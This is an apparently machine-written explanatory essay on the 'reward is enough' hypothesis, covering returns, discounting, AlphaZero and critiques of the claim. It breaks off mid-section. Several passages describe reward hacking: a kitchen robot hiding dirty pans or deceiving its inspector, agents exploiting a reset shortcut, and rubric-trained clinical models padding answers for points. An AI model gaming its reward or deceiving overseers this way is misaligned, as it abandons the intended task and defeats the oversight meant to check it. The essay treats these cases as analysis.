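# The reward-is-enough hypothesis, and whether rich environments make simple rewards sufficient

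## Reward, environment and three meanings of "enough"

The reward-is-enough hypothesis, proposed by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) in *Reward is enough*, holds that perception, language, planning, social skill and the other abilities associated with intelligence can all arise from maximising a numerical reward in a sufficiently complex world. All four worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the field the claim comes from. Some critics deny that maximising a single number can produce all these abilities. Others accept that it can, but reply that the same process will also produce whatever unintended behaviour happens to score well. The disagreement matters to anyone who has to specify how an AI system should behave, because it bears on how much of that behaviour a simple reward can specify.

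### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its standard formulation splits every problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Silver and colleagues count even a robot's own body, including its sensors and motors, as part of its environment.

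At each time step *t*, the agent receives an observation and responds with an action, and the environment then produces the next observation. The agent may use its whole history of observations and actions to choose what to do. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it has observed, and learning means changing that policy.

Along with each observation comes a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal at that moment. In one of the 2021 paper's examples the agent controls a kitchen robot and the reward measures how clean the kitchen is. The quantity to maximise is the total over time, known as the return. Its most common form is a discounted sum:

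$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step *t*, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Take an episode (a run with a definite end) of three steps. The robot empties a cupboard to get at a spill, which makes the kitchen messier (reward −1), mops the spill (0), and puts everything back (+10). With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return from the start is

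$$G_0 = -1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 7.1$$

Suppose another policy has the robot wipe the counter immediately and then stand idle, for rewards of 4, 0 and 0. Its return is 4, so emptying the cupboard is better. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, however, the return from emptying the cupboard falls to −1 + 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 1.5, while wiping the counter still returns 4. Wiping the counter is now better, even though the kitchen and the individual rewards haven't changed. The way of adding up rewards is therefore part of the goal, and someone has to choose it. Silver and colleagues allow a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum, or an average per step. When chance affects the outcome, the objective is the expected return, which is the average over the possible runs.

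### The reward as a stand-in

In this set-up the goal comes from outside the agent. Gershman (2025) objects to this in *Subjective functions*. He thinks the ability to make up new objectives may be an important part of human-like intelligence, and he proposes agents that select their own goals. The standard picture is still accurate for most engineered systems, where a designer wants something and a separate agent does the maximising. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) calls this the case of "objective goals" and distinguishes it from the "subjective" case, where the agent that maximises also holds the preferences.

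The designer has to express the intended goal as a numerical reward, which is usually a proxy that stands in for the goal but agrees with it only in some situations. The kitchen robot is an example. A footnote in the 2021 paper suggests that occasional human inspection could measure cleanliness, which would make the inspector's verdict the robot's reward. A robot that hid the dirty pans in a cupboard before each inspection might do less work and get as much reward as one that washed them.

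Reward hacking is scoring highly on the reward while failing to do what the designer intended. It can happen even when the learning works correctly, because the highest-scoring behaviour can differ from the intended one.

A small calculation shows how the gap can arise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies language models trained to answer clinical questions, with a reward that comes from a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a fixed number of points. If criterion *i* has weight $w_i$ and the model satisfies it with probability $p_i$, the expected reward is proportional to $\sum_i w_i p_i$. A correct triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care) and a reminder to stay hydrated earn the same. The triage decision takes clinical reasoning that the model does not reliably have, while the reminder takes almost none, so maximising expected reward does not favour the triage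 decision. The paper notes that this describes the objective and does not prove where training will end up. To check the incentive without training anything, the researchers altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, while naming a concrete item without analysing it raised it substantially.

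Designers also choose proxies on purpose, because the true goal can be too hard to learn from. In 2016 Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated glider to climb in rising air. The obvious reward was the altitude gained by the end of each flight, with a large penalty for touching the ground. The glider failed to learn from that reward over flights of realistic length. It learned best when the reward at every step combined the wind's vertical speed and vertical acceleration. Silver and colleagues allow for such proxies, noting that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal as long as the designer picks it to serve that goal.

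Choosing a reward is hard partly because training can settle on other behaviour even when the reward favours the intended one. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an experiment with a hand-designed reward for satisfying hunger-like needs. The agents also had a low-effort action that reset those needs. They learned to use it and stopped solving the task, although solving the task was the best policy under that reward. Anyone who writes a reward has to consider this failure as well as the clinical rubric's, where the objective gives no reason to do the difficult thing.

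### Two hypotheses with similar names

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives. The reward-is-enough hypothesis, which Silver and colleagues put forward in 2021, is about intelligence. It holds that each of the abilities that make up intelligence can be seen as "subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that it helps an agent collect reward in its environment.

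The 2021 paper distinguishes the reward hypothesis from the reward-is-enough hypothesis in a footnote. The reward hypothesis is the speculation that rewards can represent all goals. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities an agent develops, without anyone asking for them, while pursuing any one such goal.

Either the reward hypothesis or the 2021 claim could be false while the other is true. Theorists have shown that certain restricted kinds of reward can't express some goals. Even if no reward could express them, the 2021 claim would still hold if some other goal, such as satisfying hunger or maintaining cleanliness, can be expressed as a reward and pursuing it produces the abilities associated with intelligence. Conversely, if every goal can be expressed as a reward but agents can get by on narrow tricks in whatever environment they inhabit, the reward hypothesis would be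 true and the 2021 claim false.

The older claim, the reward hypothesis, has to be made more precise before anyone can test it. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories, the full sequences of observations and actions an agent might experience. They take the hypothesis to be that for any such preferences, there exist a reward function and a discount for which ranking policies by return gives the same order as ranking them by the goal. They then ask which preferences satisfy this. *On Tasks and Rewards*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, instead separates the question of what a task is from the question of which signal can express it. A task might be a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of them. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest step cannot express even a task as simple as "always go in the same direction". The reward hypothesis has still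 been very influential. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of three assumptions that have shaped how researchers think about the subject.

The two hypotheses are easy to confuse. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Bowling and colleagues point out that if one accepts this definition and also accepts that every goal is a reward, then solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI. Here, "solving reinforcement learning" means being able to maximise any reward. The 2021 paper makes the bolder conjecture that an agent with one simple reward, in the right environment, would become generally intelligent.

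### Enough for what?

The word "enough" in the paper's title invites at least three questions, and people who argue about the paper are often answering different ones.

- Can a reward express the goal?
- Does maximising the reward produce broad abilities?
- Does maximising the reward produce the intended behaviour?

The 2021 paper "Reward is enough" argues that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. It assumes that rewards can express a wide variety of goals, which is all its argument needs, and makes no sustained case that reward-maximising agents will do what their designers intended. In a 2021 interview published by AIhub, the interviewer suggested that, in Sutton's view, an agent trying to maximise reward in some general context will become generally intelligent. Sutton replied that this was "not unfair".

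A reward can be enough to produce an ability without being enough to produce the behaviour people want. Silver and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, which would need, among other abilities, social intelligence "to encourage young children to make less mess". A robot that kept the kitchen just as clean by frightening the children out of the room would also need social intelligence, to read them and predict their reactions. Both robots confirm the hypothesis, but the family wanted only the first, and the cleanliness reward does not distinguish between them.

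The paper also suggests that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal", since many different rewards would require similar abilities. This robustness is a strength of the hypothesis, but if a reward for cleanliness and a reward for collecting round pebbles would both produce a capable agent, then the agent's capability is no evidence that its designer picked the right reward.

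Expression and behaviour are easier to confuse, because a reward that captured the goal perfectly seems to guarantee the right behaviour. But the designer still has to find that reward, and training has to yield an agent that maximises it. Another McGill lecture on the 2021 paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, discusses the difficulty of finding the right reward separately, and says that doing so is "surprisingly easy" under certain circumstances. Those circumstances include having a precise description of the task, which designers often lack. Training failed for the agents that pressed the reset button, which did not behave as intended even though the intended behaviour was optimal under their reward.

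### One rich world or many tasks

The 2021 argument depends on the environment. A reward for winning at noughts and crosses will not teach an agent to talk. Silver and colleagues expect the abilities to come from a rich environment, a single world so varied that scoring well in it takes many different skills, and their model for it is nature. Other researchers had studied generalisation as transfer from one environment to another, and had measured general intelligence across a set of environments. Silver and colleagues instead consider one continuing stream of experience. An animal that eats fruit, for example, meets a new tree every day, and may be injured or face a drought. These situations overlap and recur, and no labels mark where one task stops and the next begins.

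A broad training distribution is a different thing: training across many separate tasks or worlds. If $\pi$ is the policy and $\varepsilon$ an environment together with its reward, the objective in one rich environment is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi, \varepsilon]$$

whereas with a broad distribution $D$ of environments it is to maximise the average over draws from $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim D}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi, \varepsilon]\,\big]$$

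Mathematically, a collection of tasks can be treated as a single environment by drawing the task at random and making the draw part of the starting state. The 2021 paper's definition of an environment allows this, since it permits random starting states and resets. But a collection of tasks still differs from a single rich world in where the variety comes from and how the problems connect. In a single rich world, the agent's earlier choices help determine which problems it meets later, and one reward has to cover all of them. In a collection of tasks, each problem typically starts afresh, and people have to decide which tasks to include, in what proportions, and what counts as success on each.

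Much of the later practice uses the broad distribution. Developers of language models assemble large collections of problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. For many of these problems they use a verifiable reward, which is computed automatically by checking whether the final answer is correct or the solution passes a test. They use this approach partly because rich worlds are scarce. According to the McGill lecture on the 2021 paper, the natural world is rich enough and some simulated worlds may be similar, but most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough".

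This makes recent systems harder to use as evidence for the 2021 claim. A model that gained broad abilities from thousands of separately scored tasks would show that reward can train many skills. But it would be weaker evidence for the 2021 claim, because people chose the tasks and wrote a check to score each one, which nobody had to do in the squirrel's forest.

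## The case that reward is enough for intelligence

Researchers have often studied the abilities that make up intelligence separately, giving each its own goal. A vision system learns to label objects and a language system learns to parse sentences, while game theorists describe social intelligence as an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. This approach has worked well for single abilities, but it doesn't explain why an agent would need them or how to combine them in one system. Silver and colleagues propose that one goal, maximising reward in a complex world, accounts for all of them. For example, an animal by a river needs to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten, so nobody has to set crocodile recognition as a separate task.

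### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. The natural world is so complex that an agent needs many different abilities to succeed in it, and the worlds that artificial agents will face are presumably similar.
2. Reward measures success, so whatever behaviour maximises reward in such a world must include those abilities.
3. The single goal of maximising reward therefore contains the separate goals that researchers had set for each ability.

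The argument doesn't depend on how the agent acquired its behaviour. Sutton stressed this when the psychologist Stephen Hanson interviewed him for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson thought the paper should have explained how agents build internal models of the world. Sutton answered that it couldn't, because "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." An agent needs a model to get reward, so in his view stating the reward is enough to drive the creation of the model. He borrowed a distinction from David Marr, who separated what a brain computes and why from the algorithms and physical machinery that carry out the computation. Sutton sees reinforcement learning as a theory of what is computed and why.

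Silver and colleagues claim that object recognition, planning and other abilities will appear while an agent pursues some ordinary goal such as food. This is much stronger than the trivial claim that designers could get each ability by writing a separate reward for it, such as a point for each correctly named object. The McGill lecture on the paper calls the hypothesis "a thought experiment" and suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might have been a better title.

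The step from success to abilities is close to true by definition, which is easier to see when written out. For an ability *A*, compare the best return any policy can get with the best return a policy can get without *A*:

$$\Delta_A = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi] \;-\; \max_{\pi\ \text{without}\ A}\ \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi]$$

If the best policy with an ability earns more reward than the best policy without it, every policy that maximises reward has the ability. Suppose the best possible squirrel eats 100 nuts over a winter and the best squirrel without a memory eats 80. Any squirrel that eats more than 80 must then have a memory, while one that eats 75 may or may not have one. No real agent reaches the maximum in a world as large as ours, so the size of the gap matters. If a memory accounted for only one of the 100 nuts, a very successful squirrel could do without it.

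The argument is open to dispute almost entirely because of its premise that most abilities earn an agent a lot of reward in complex worlds. "Reward is enough" supports this premise with examples but offers no measurements.

### Roots in a definition of intelligence

The premise has a precursor in work by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They needed a way to tell an agent its goal without assuming that it understands language, and took their solution from animal training. A dog can't follow an explanation of a trick, but it can learn one from treats. Their agent therefore receives a reward signal, and its score for intelligence is a weighted sum of the rewards it can expect across all computable environments:

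$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess.

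Legg and Hutter measured an agent's intelligence by summing its reward across infinitely many environments. Silver and colleagues also rely on reward, but they expect a single environment to require the same flexibility if it is varied enough. One attraction of this approach is that an agent can act in a single environment, whereas Legg and Hutter's sum can't be computed.

But Legg and Hutter also imagine a very complex, structured environment in which the agent always gets the maximum reward, whatever it does. Every policy is optimal there, including doing nothing. Similarly, a squirrel in a cage with a full feeder could watch the whole forest and need none of the skills for living in it. The 2021 argument therefore works only if the agent has to deal with the environment's complexity to get its reward.

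*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a formal result for one ability, predicting the environment. It proves that any agent that comes close enough to the best performance on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices. Goals of greater "depth" require more planning, and if an agent can achieve all goals of depth *n*, the recovered model's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the depth halves the error. The original theorem covered only environments that the agent can observe completely, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partially observed environments and to less general agents.

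This is good support for the idea that competence requires knowledge. It bears less directly on a single reward, since the agents in the theorem are given many different goals and do well on them. A result like this would apply to an agent with one reward only if collecting that reward took skill at many subgoals. Silver and colleagues believe it does in nature, where an animal has to forage, fight and flee to eat and reproduce.

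### The squirrel, the kitchen robot and the pebble collector

The paper's two main examples are a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger and a robot whose reward is a clean kitchen. Silver and colleagues list the abilities that each would need:

| Ability | Squirrel | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | identify good nuts | tell clean utensils from dirty ones |
| Knowledge | understand nuts | understand utensils |
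| Motor control | collect nuts | handle utensils |
| Planning | choose where to hide nuts | not listed |
| Memory | recall the hiding places | recall where utensils are |
| Language | not listed | predict mess from conversation |
| Social intelligence | bluff about the hiding places to prevent theft | encourage children to make less mess |

Most of these abilities have to cover a huge range of cases. The squirrel has to handle nuts differently on a branch, in soil and in snow, and also when it is old or injured. The robot has to recognise a fork in clutter, in glare or under dried food. Because of this variety, Silver and colleagues doubt that a designer could program the right behaviour in advance.

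The squirrel is the more convincing example, because squirrels exist and have the listed abilities. It is still unclear whether a squirrel's brain really maximises one quantity, and *Reward is enough* claims only that the squirrel's behaviour "may be understood" that way. For the robot, it is uncertain whether the abilities are needed. Understanding talk around the dinner table might help it predict mess, but if a robot with no language could keep the kitchen almost as clean, language would add little reward, and the robot would be under little pressure to learn it.

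"Reward is enough" uses the example of a pebble-collecting agent to answer the objection that only a carefully designed reward could produce general intelligence. The agent receives a reward of +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To do this well, it may need to classify and handle pebbles, find its way to pebble beaches, store what it collects, and understand how waves and tides move pebbles. To do it better still, it may need to persuade people to help, use tools and vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent technology, or build a corporation.

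The example supports the claim in "Reward is enough" that many different rewards would lead to intelligence. A squirrel that maximised survival time or minimised pain would still need to perceive, move and manipulate things. The paper even says that the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal" to the goal. Critics have compared the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

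How far up this list of abilities the reward reaches depends on the horizon as well. Suppose a collector can pick up 100 pebbles a day by hand, or spend 1,000 days building a quarry that then produces 10,000 a day. With a daily discount factor $\gamma$, the value of the quarry plan divided by the value of collecting by hand is

$$\frac{\gamma^{1000} \times 10{,}000}{100} = 100\,\gamma^{1000}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the quarry is worth less than 0.5% as much as the beach, and the best collector never learns to quarry. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the quarry is worth about 37 times as much as the beach. Legg and Hutter note more generally that a discount factor gives an agent an effective horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Robustness to the reward signal therefore doesn't extend to the discount factor, because a designer could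 reward almost anything and still get a simple agent by setting $\gamma$ too low.

### How the paper derives language and generalisation

Silver and colleagues apply their hypothesis to seven abilities: knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence. Language looks like one of the hardest cases, and in 2021 it already had a successful single objective, predicting text in a large corpus. Silver and colleagues accept that this objective had brought together problems that researchers used to study separately, from grammar to dialogue, but they argue that prediction alone may leave out much of what language does.

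People talk while doing other things, such as carrying an awkward object together, and mix their words with gestures. They also adapt their language to get results, as when a salesperson tries to sell more or a politician tries to win votes. The language that is useful depends on the situation. For example, a miner needs to talk about the stability of rocks and a farmer about the fertility of soil. Unforeseen problems, such as controlling a new disease, can call for language that no existing text contains.

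The derivation of language from reward treats speech as another kind of action and hearing as another kind of observation. An agent can avoid harm by understanding a shouted warning, or get an object without walking over to it by telling a dog to fetch. If food depends on following directions, giving instructions for growing crops, or negotiating with neighbours over many years, then an agent rewarded for getting food needs increasingly complex language to do so, and grammar doesn't have to be rewarded separately.

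This explains why language is useful among others who already speak, but it explains less about how a beginner would learn it. Hanson raised a version of this problem in the interview, recalling the old objection to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner that it is hard to identify the reward when a child learns to talk. A mother corrects "we go to the store" to "we went to the store", and the child repeats the mistake. Sutton replied that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviourism, studies what goes on inside the mind, but he did not identify the reward. On the 2021 paper's account, it would have to come later, from what the child gains by speaking better.

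"Reward is enough" bases its argument for generalisation on the limits of the agent. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or Africa, faced polar bears or lions, hunted or farmed, or gone blind or deaf. The knowledge needed for every possible life is far more than one agent can hold, so the agent has to learn what its own life requires. Since no two days are the same, it earns reward only if what it learned from past situations carries over to new ones.

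"Reward is enough" treats generalisation as doing well later in the same world. This describes an animal's life reasonably well, but it leaves out the ability to cope somewhere new, which engineers often want. A robot that generalises very well from one day to the next in a kitchen meets the paper's standard, but its owner still doesn't know how it would behave in a hospital.

### From maximising reward to learning to maximise it

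So far the argument describes an agent that already maximises reward. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that the most general and scalable way to get such an agent is to have it learn by trial and error. They also conjecture that a powerful enough learner in a rich environment will in practice develop general intelligence. They reason that an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its return must eventually develop any ability its environment repeatedly requires.

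"Reward is enough" does "not offer any theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency" of reinforcement learning agents (how much experience they need). The speed of learning and the abilities that emerge will depend on the environment, the algorithm and its inductive biases (the built-in assumptions that steer what it learns). The paper also acknowledges that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. So the hypothesis could be true and the conjecture false if the best policy in our world required every ability but no learner could find it in a reasonable time.

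Some abilities are needed before they can be learned. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. "Reward Is Enough" attributes such knowledge to evolution in animals and to design in machines, so even on the paper's account, a designer may have to supply something besides the reward. The paper predicts that the share of innate knowledge will shrink as environments become richer and lives longer.

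"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero as its main example of successful learning. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its reward is 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had split the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero had one objective and learned all of these skills together, as well as others that researchers had never managed to formalise, such as balancing influence against territory.

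Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain how the learning works. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of the final result. Before each move in training, a search runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network, and produces an improved set of move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends with result *z*, the program adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

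$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Reducing $(z - v)^2$ brings the estimate closer to the actual result. Reducing $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}$ moves the network's choices towards those of the search. The last term keeps the parameters small. The formula has no term for king safety or the value of a rook, and the result of the game is the only standard of good play.

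In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also discovered for itself the 12 openings that people play most often. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game and its objective did not encourage human-like play. This does not show that the network uses those concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that do not occur in human ones. For example, AlphaZero puts less weight on the material value of pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Four of the world's top grandmasters worked with the researchers to test whether people could understand and apply AlphaZero's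 concepts.

AlphaZero is strong evidence that one sparse reward can produce many abilities that nobody specified, including some that no human could have taught. It is much weaker evidence about rich environments. DeepMind gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search used to look ahead and to score finished games, and designed the network's inputs and outputs to fit the board. A robot in a kitchen has no complete set of rules for predicting what happens next. DeepMind also trained a separate copy for each game, so no single agent had to be good at more than one.

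The chess version of AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in training, which would take a person playing one game an hour without a break about 5,000 years. Simulated games can be run in such numbers, but a robot learning to cook can't make 44 million practice dinners. Silver and colleagues concede that AlphaZero and their other examples, agents that play Atari video games and robot arms that grasp objects, are "far narrower in scope" than the environments of natural intelligence, but they count them as "some practical evidence" for their hypothesis.

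### Replies to objections

At the end of their paper, Silver and colleagues ask which environment would produce the most intelligence, but they decline to name one. The friends, teachers, tools and libraries that a person meets will shape what the person can do, but a human brain acquires sophisticated abilities in any culture. They expect different environments to produce different and equally impressive forms of intelligence, such as echolocation in bats and song in whales. Their answer is fair for intelligence in general but offers little to someone who wants a particular ability. They grant that the choice of environment may be of great interest in that case.

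Supervised learning, in which a system learns to copy correct answers from human examples, can reproduce what people already do. But Silver and colleagues argue that it can't be enough for an agent with non-human goals in non-human environments, and that even with plenty of data it may miss creative solutions that people have never shown. They make a similar argument about offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without acting. For example, a large data set of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts can find gaps in its knowledge and test new behaviour. Silver and Sutton returned to this theme in a 2025 essay.

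AlphaZero's un-human chess supports the claim that learning from reward can take a system beyond human ability. "Reward is Enough" makes a weaker case about reaching human ability, because a system that could do only what people have already written down or demonstrated would still have most of the abilities on the paper's list.

"Reward is enough" treats evolution as a form of reward maximisation, though it may seem a rival explanation because natural selection produced the only general intelligence we know of. In the paper's account, reproductive success is one possible reward, which a whole population maximises through mutation and crossover. An individual's trial-and-error learning then explains how a baby's brain becomes an adult's. In the AIhub interview, Sutton also cited evolution, alongside AlphaZero, as proof that a simple goal can lead to enormous complexity.

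But evolution also provides an awkward counterexample. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Bacteria live in the same natural world as people and reproduce extremely well without language or planning. Silver and colleagues' definitions suggest a possible answer, because they count an agent's body as part of its environment. A bacterium can sense and affect very little of the world, so by these definitions its environment isn't rich. This answer is consistent, but it makes richness depend on the agent's body, which means that placing an agent in a complex world doesn't by itself create a need for intelligence.

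The last objection is that a reward signal carries too little information to learn from. The authors reply that an agent can use everything it observes to help it get reward. It can learn to predict future observations and use the predictions to plan, or it can watch what other agents do. It can also learn a value function, an estimate *V* of the return still to come. Sutton described this to Hanson as an intuitive sense of how well one is doing. In one common method, the agent learns from the temporal-difference error, the amount by which things have turned out better or worse than it expected:

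$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

A chess player with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) estimates the value of a position at 0.1. The opponent blunders, and the estimate rises to 0.6. The reward is still 0, but the error is 0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the player learns in the middle of the game. Sutton identifies this error with dopamine in the brain. In his example, a researcher feels good when a grant comes through, before spending any of the money, because the future suddenly looks better.

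Value functions help an agent learn from a sparse reward, but the agent has to receive some reward first. If it never wins, it can't learn to predict wins. Silver and colleagues themselves write that over long or endless streams of experience "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". AlphaZero could do without feedback during play because chess games are short and it played millions of them against an equally weak opponent. In a longer task, somebody may have to decide what counts as progress and reward it along the way, as the researchers who trained the simulated glider had to do.

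### Intended behaviour in the 2021 paper

Silver and colleagues discuss intended behaviour only briefly, mainly when they define reward. They note that people can supply reward by reinforcing the behaviour they want, giving a thumbs-up, answering a survey later or commenting in ordinary language. Such feedback can express "seemingly fuzzy goals", where a person will know a good result when they see it. The same idea applies in the footnote about occasional human inspection of the kitchen, where the inspector can recognise a clean kitchen without having to define one.

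The paper does not discuss safety. It considers the choice of reward only in terms of whether intelligence would emerge, and for that purpose almost any reward will do. It lists positive feedback from the user as an alternative reward for the kitchen robot, because earning it would require similar abilities to keeping the kitchen clean. The two rewards are quite different for the family, since a robot can please its user without cleaning the kitchen. The paper also counts bluffing and hiding information among the social skills an agent may need around other agents. Those agents include the kitchen inspector, whom the robot might learn to deceive.

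"Reward is enough" also states that a single number can represent a weighted combination of several objectives, or a particular attitude to risk. Sutton defended the single number in the interview, saying that people who seem to be choosing between goals, such as a good home life and a good career, are really choosing between strategies for one ultimate goal, and that people are good at such trade-offs. Hanson then described laboratory animals that ignored a bowl of free food and kept pressing a lever to get theirs, and he suggested that rewards are "high dimensional things". Sutton replied that rewards probably include intrinsic motivation, since people value understanding the world separately from benefits such as food and drink. He left open whether reward therefore needs more than one dimension ("Maybe, but maybe not"), but he loves the simplicity of a single number and would keep it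 as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could.

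## The case that a single reward is too little

Sutton's null hypothesis soon had opponents, and at least four replies to the 2021 paper have "reward is not enough" somewhere in their titles. Their objections differ. Some critics think the hypothesis fits any behaviour and therefore explains none. Others point to structure in brains and game-playing programs that did not come from any single reward. A third group accepts that intelligence serves reward but denies that the reward can be one number.

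### Explaining behaviour after the fact

Herbert Roitblat argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the hypothesis is circular. He reduces the 2021 argument to three statements: maximising reward produces intelligence, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at achieving them. Together they mean that agents that are good at getting reward are good at getting reward. Roitblat compares this to the Molière character who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

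He also revives Noam Chomsky's criticism of Skinner. Suppose someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would assume that the person had previously been rewarded for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. If the person had said "crooked" or "let's get some lunch", Skinner would have assumed a different past reward. Nobody could identify the reward in any of these cases.

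Any behaviour maximises some reward, such as one that gives 1 whenever an agent acts as that behaviour prescribes and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* that, for any policy that picks one definite action in each state, some reward makes that policy the best. Saying that a squirrel maximises some reward therefore rules out no behaviour, not even sitting on a branch until it starves.

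The 2021 claim is not so empty, because Silver and colleagues expect abilities to arise from rewards that have nothing to do with them, and that could be false. Someone could fix the reward in advance, as with the pebble collector, and predict that a good collector will need language. A collector that gathered more pebbles than every rival without using language would count against the prediction. The prediction isn't circular, because nobody defines language as the ability to collect pebbles.

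But the word "rich" can make the argument circular again. If the collector never learns to talk, a defender can say that its beach was not rich enough to require talking. Unless researchers measure richness separately from the abilities that appear, no result can count against the hypothesis. Observers also infer an animal's reward largely from what it does, whereas a designer writes a machine's reward before the machine does anything, so machines make a fairer test than animals. AlphaZero offers limited support for the hypothesis, because its designers fixed the reward for winning before it learned any openings or endgames.

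The dispute is partly about what kind of statement the hypothesis is. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions of intelligence, including one based on optimising rewards, and judges them by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought such definitions were neither right nor wrong, only more or less satisfactory, and that a good one helps people formulate general laws. By that standard, defining intelligence as success at getting reward is acceptable if the definition leads to predictions, like the one about the pebble collector, rather than only redescribing what a squirrel has already done.

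Roitblat also objects that some traits are by-products, and this objection applies even if the hypothesis is not circular. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin gave the example of the decorated spandrels in St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces where arches meet. The architect chose arches, which created the spaces, and artists then decorated them. An ability could similarly develop as a by-product of others without earning any reward itself. Researchers can check this in an artificial agent by removing the ability and seeing whether the return falls, but they cannot easily do the same with a person's sense of humour.

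*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) draws on economics to reach a related conclusion. It argues that reward maximisation, like the economists' model of people as rational seekers of wealth, is an incomplete framework, useful for some behaviour but misleading as a theory of everything. Glukhov thinks the typical innovator can expect almost no personal gain, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. One could still say that innovators maximise reward by counting a sense of calling and personal fulfilment as part of it. But then, he argues, it seems impossible to tell what they are maximising or how they know they are maximising it. He makes a similar point about criminals, many of whom would earn more over a lifetime by doing something else.

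Silver and colleagues never claimed that people maximise money, so innovators who are poor do not refute them. Glukhov's point about added rewards is more damaging, at least to using humans as evidence. If the reward includes every motive a person turns out to have, it is no longer simple and the theory no longer predicts much.

### Structure that the reward did not supply

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes asks readers to imagine designing a bird's brain that already contains a circuit for judging how good a song is. The bird has to learn to sing well, and it also has to decide how to divide its time between practising and looking for food. The designer must choose which reward to give it.

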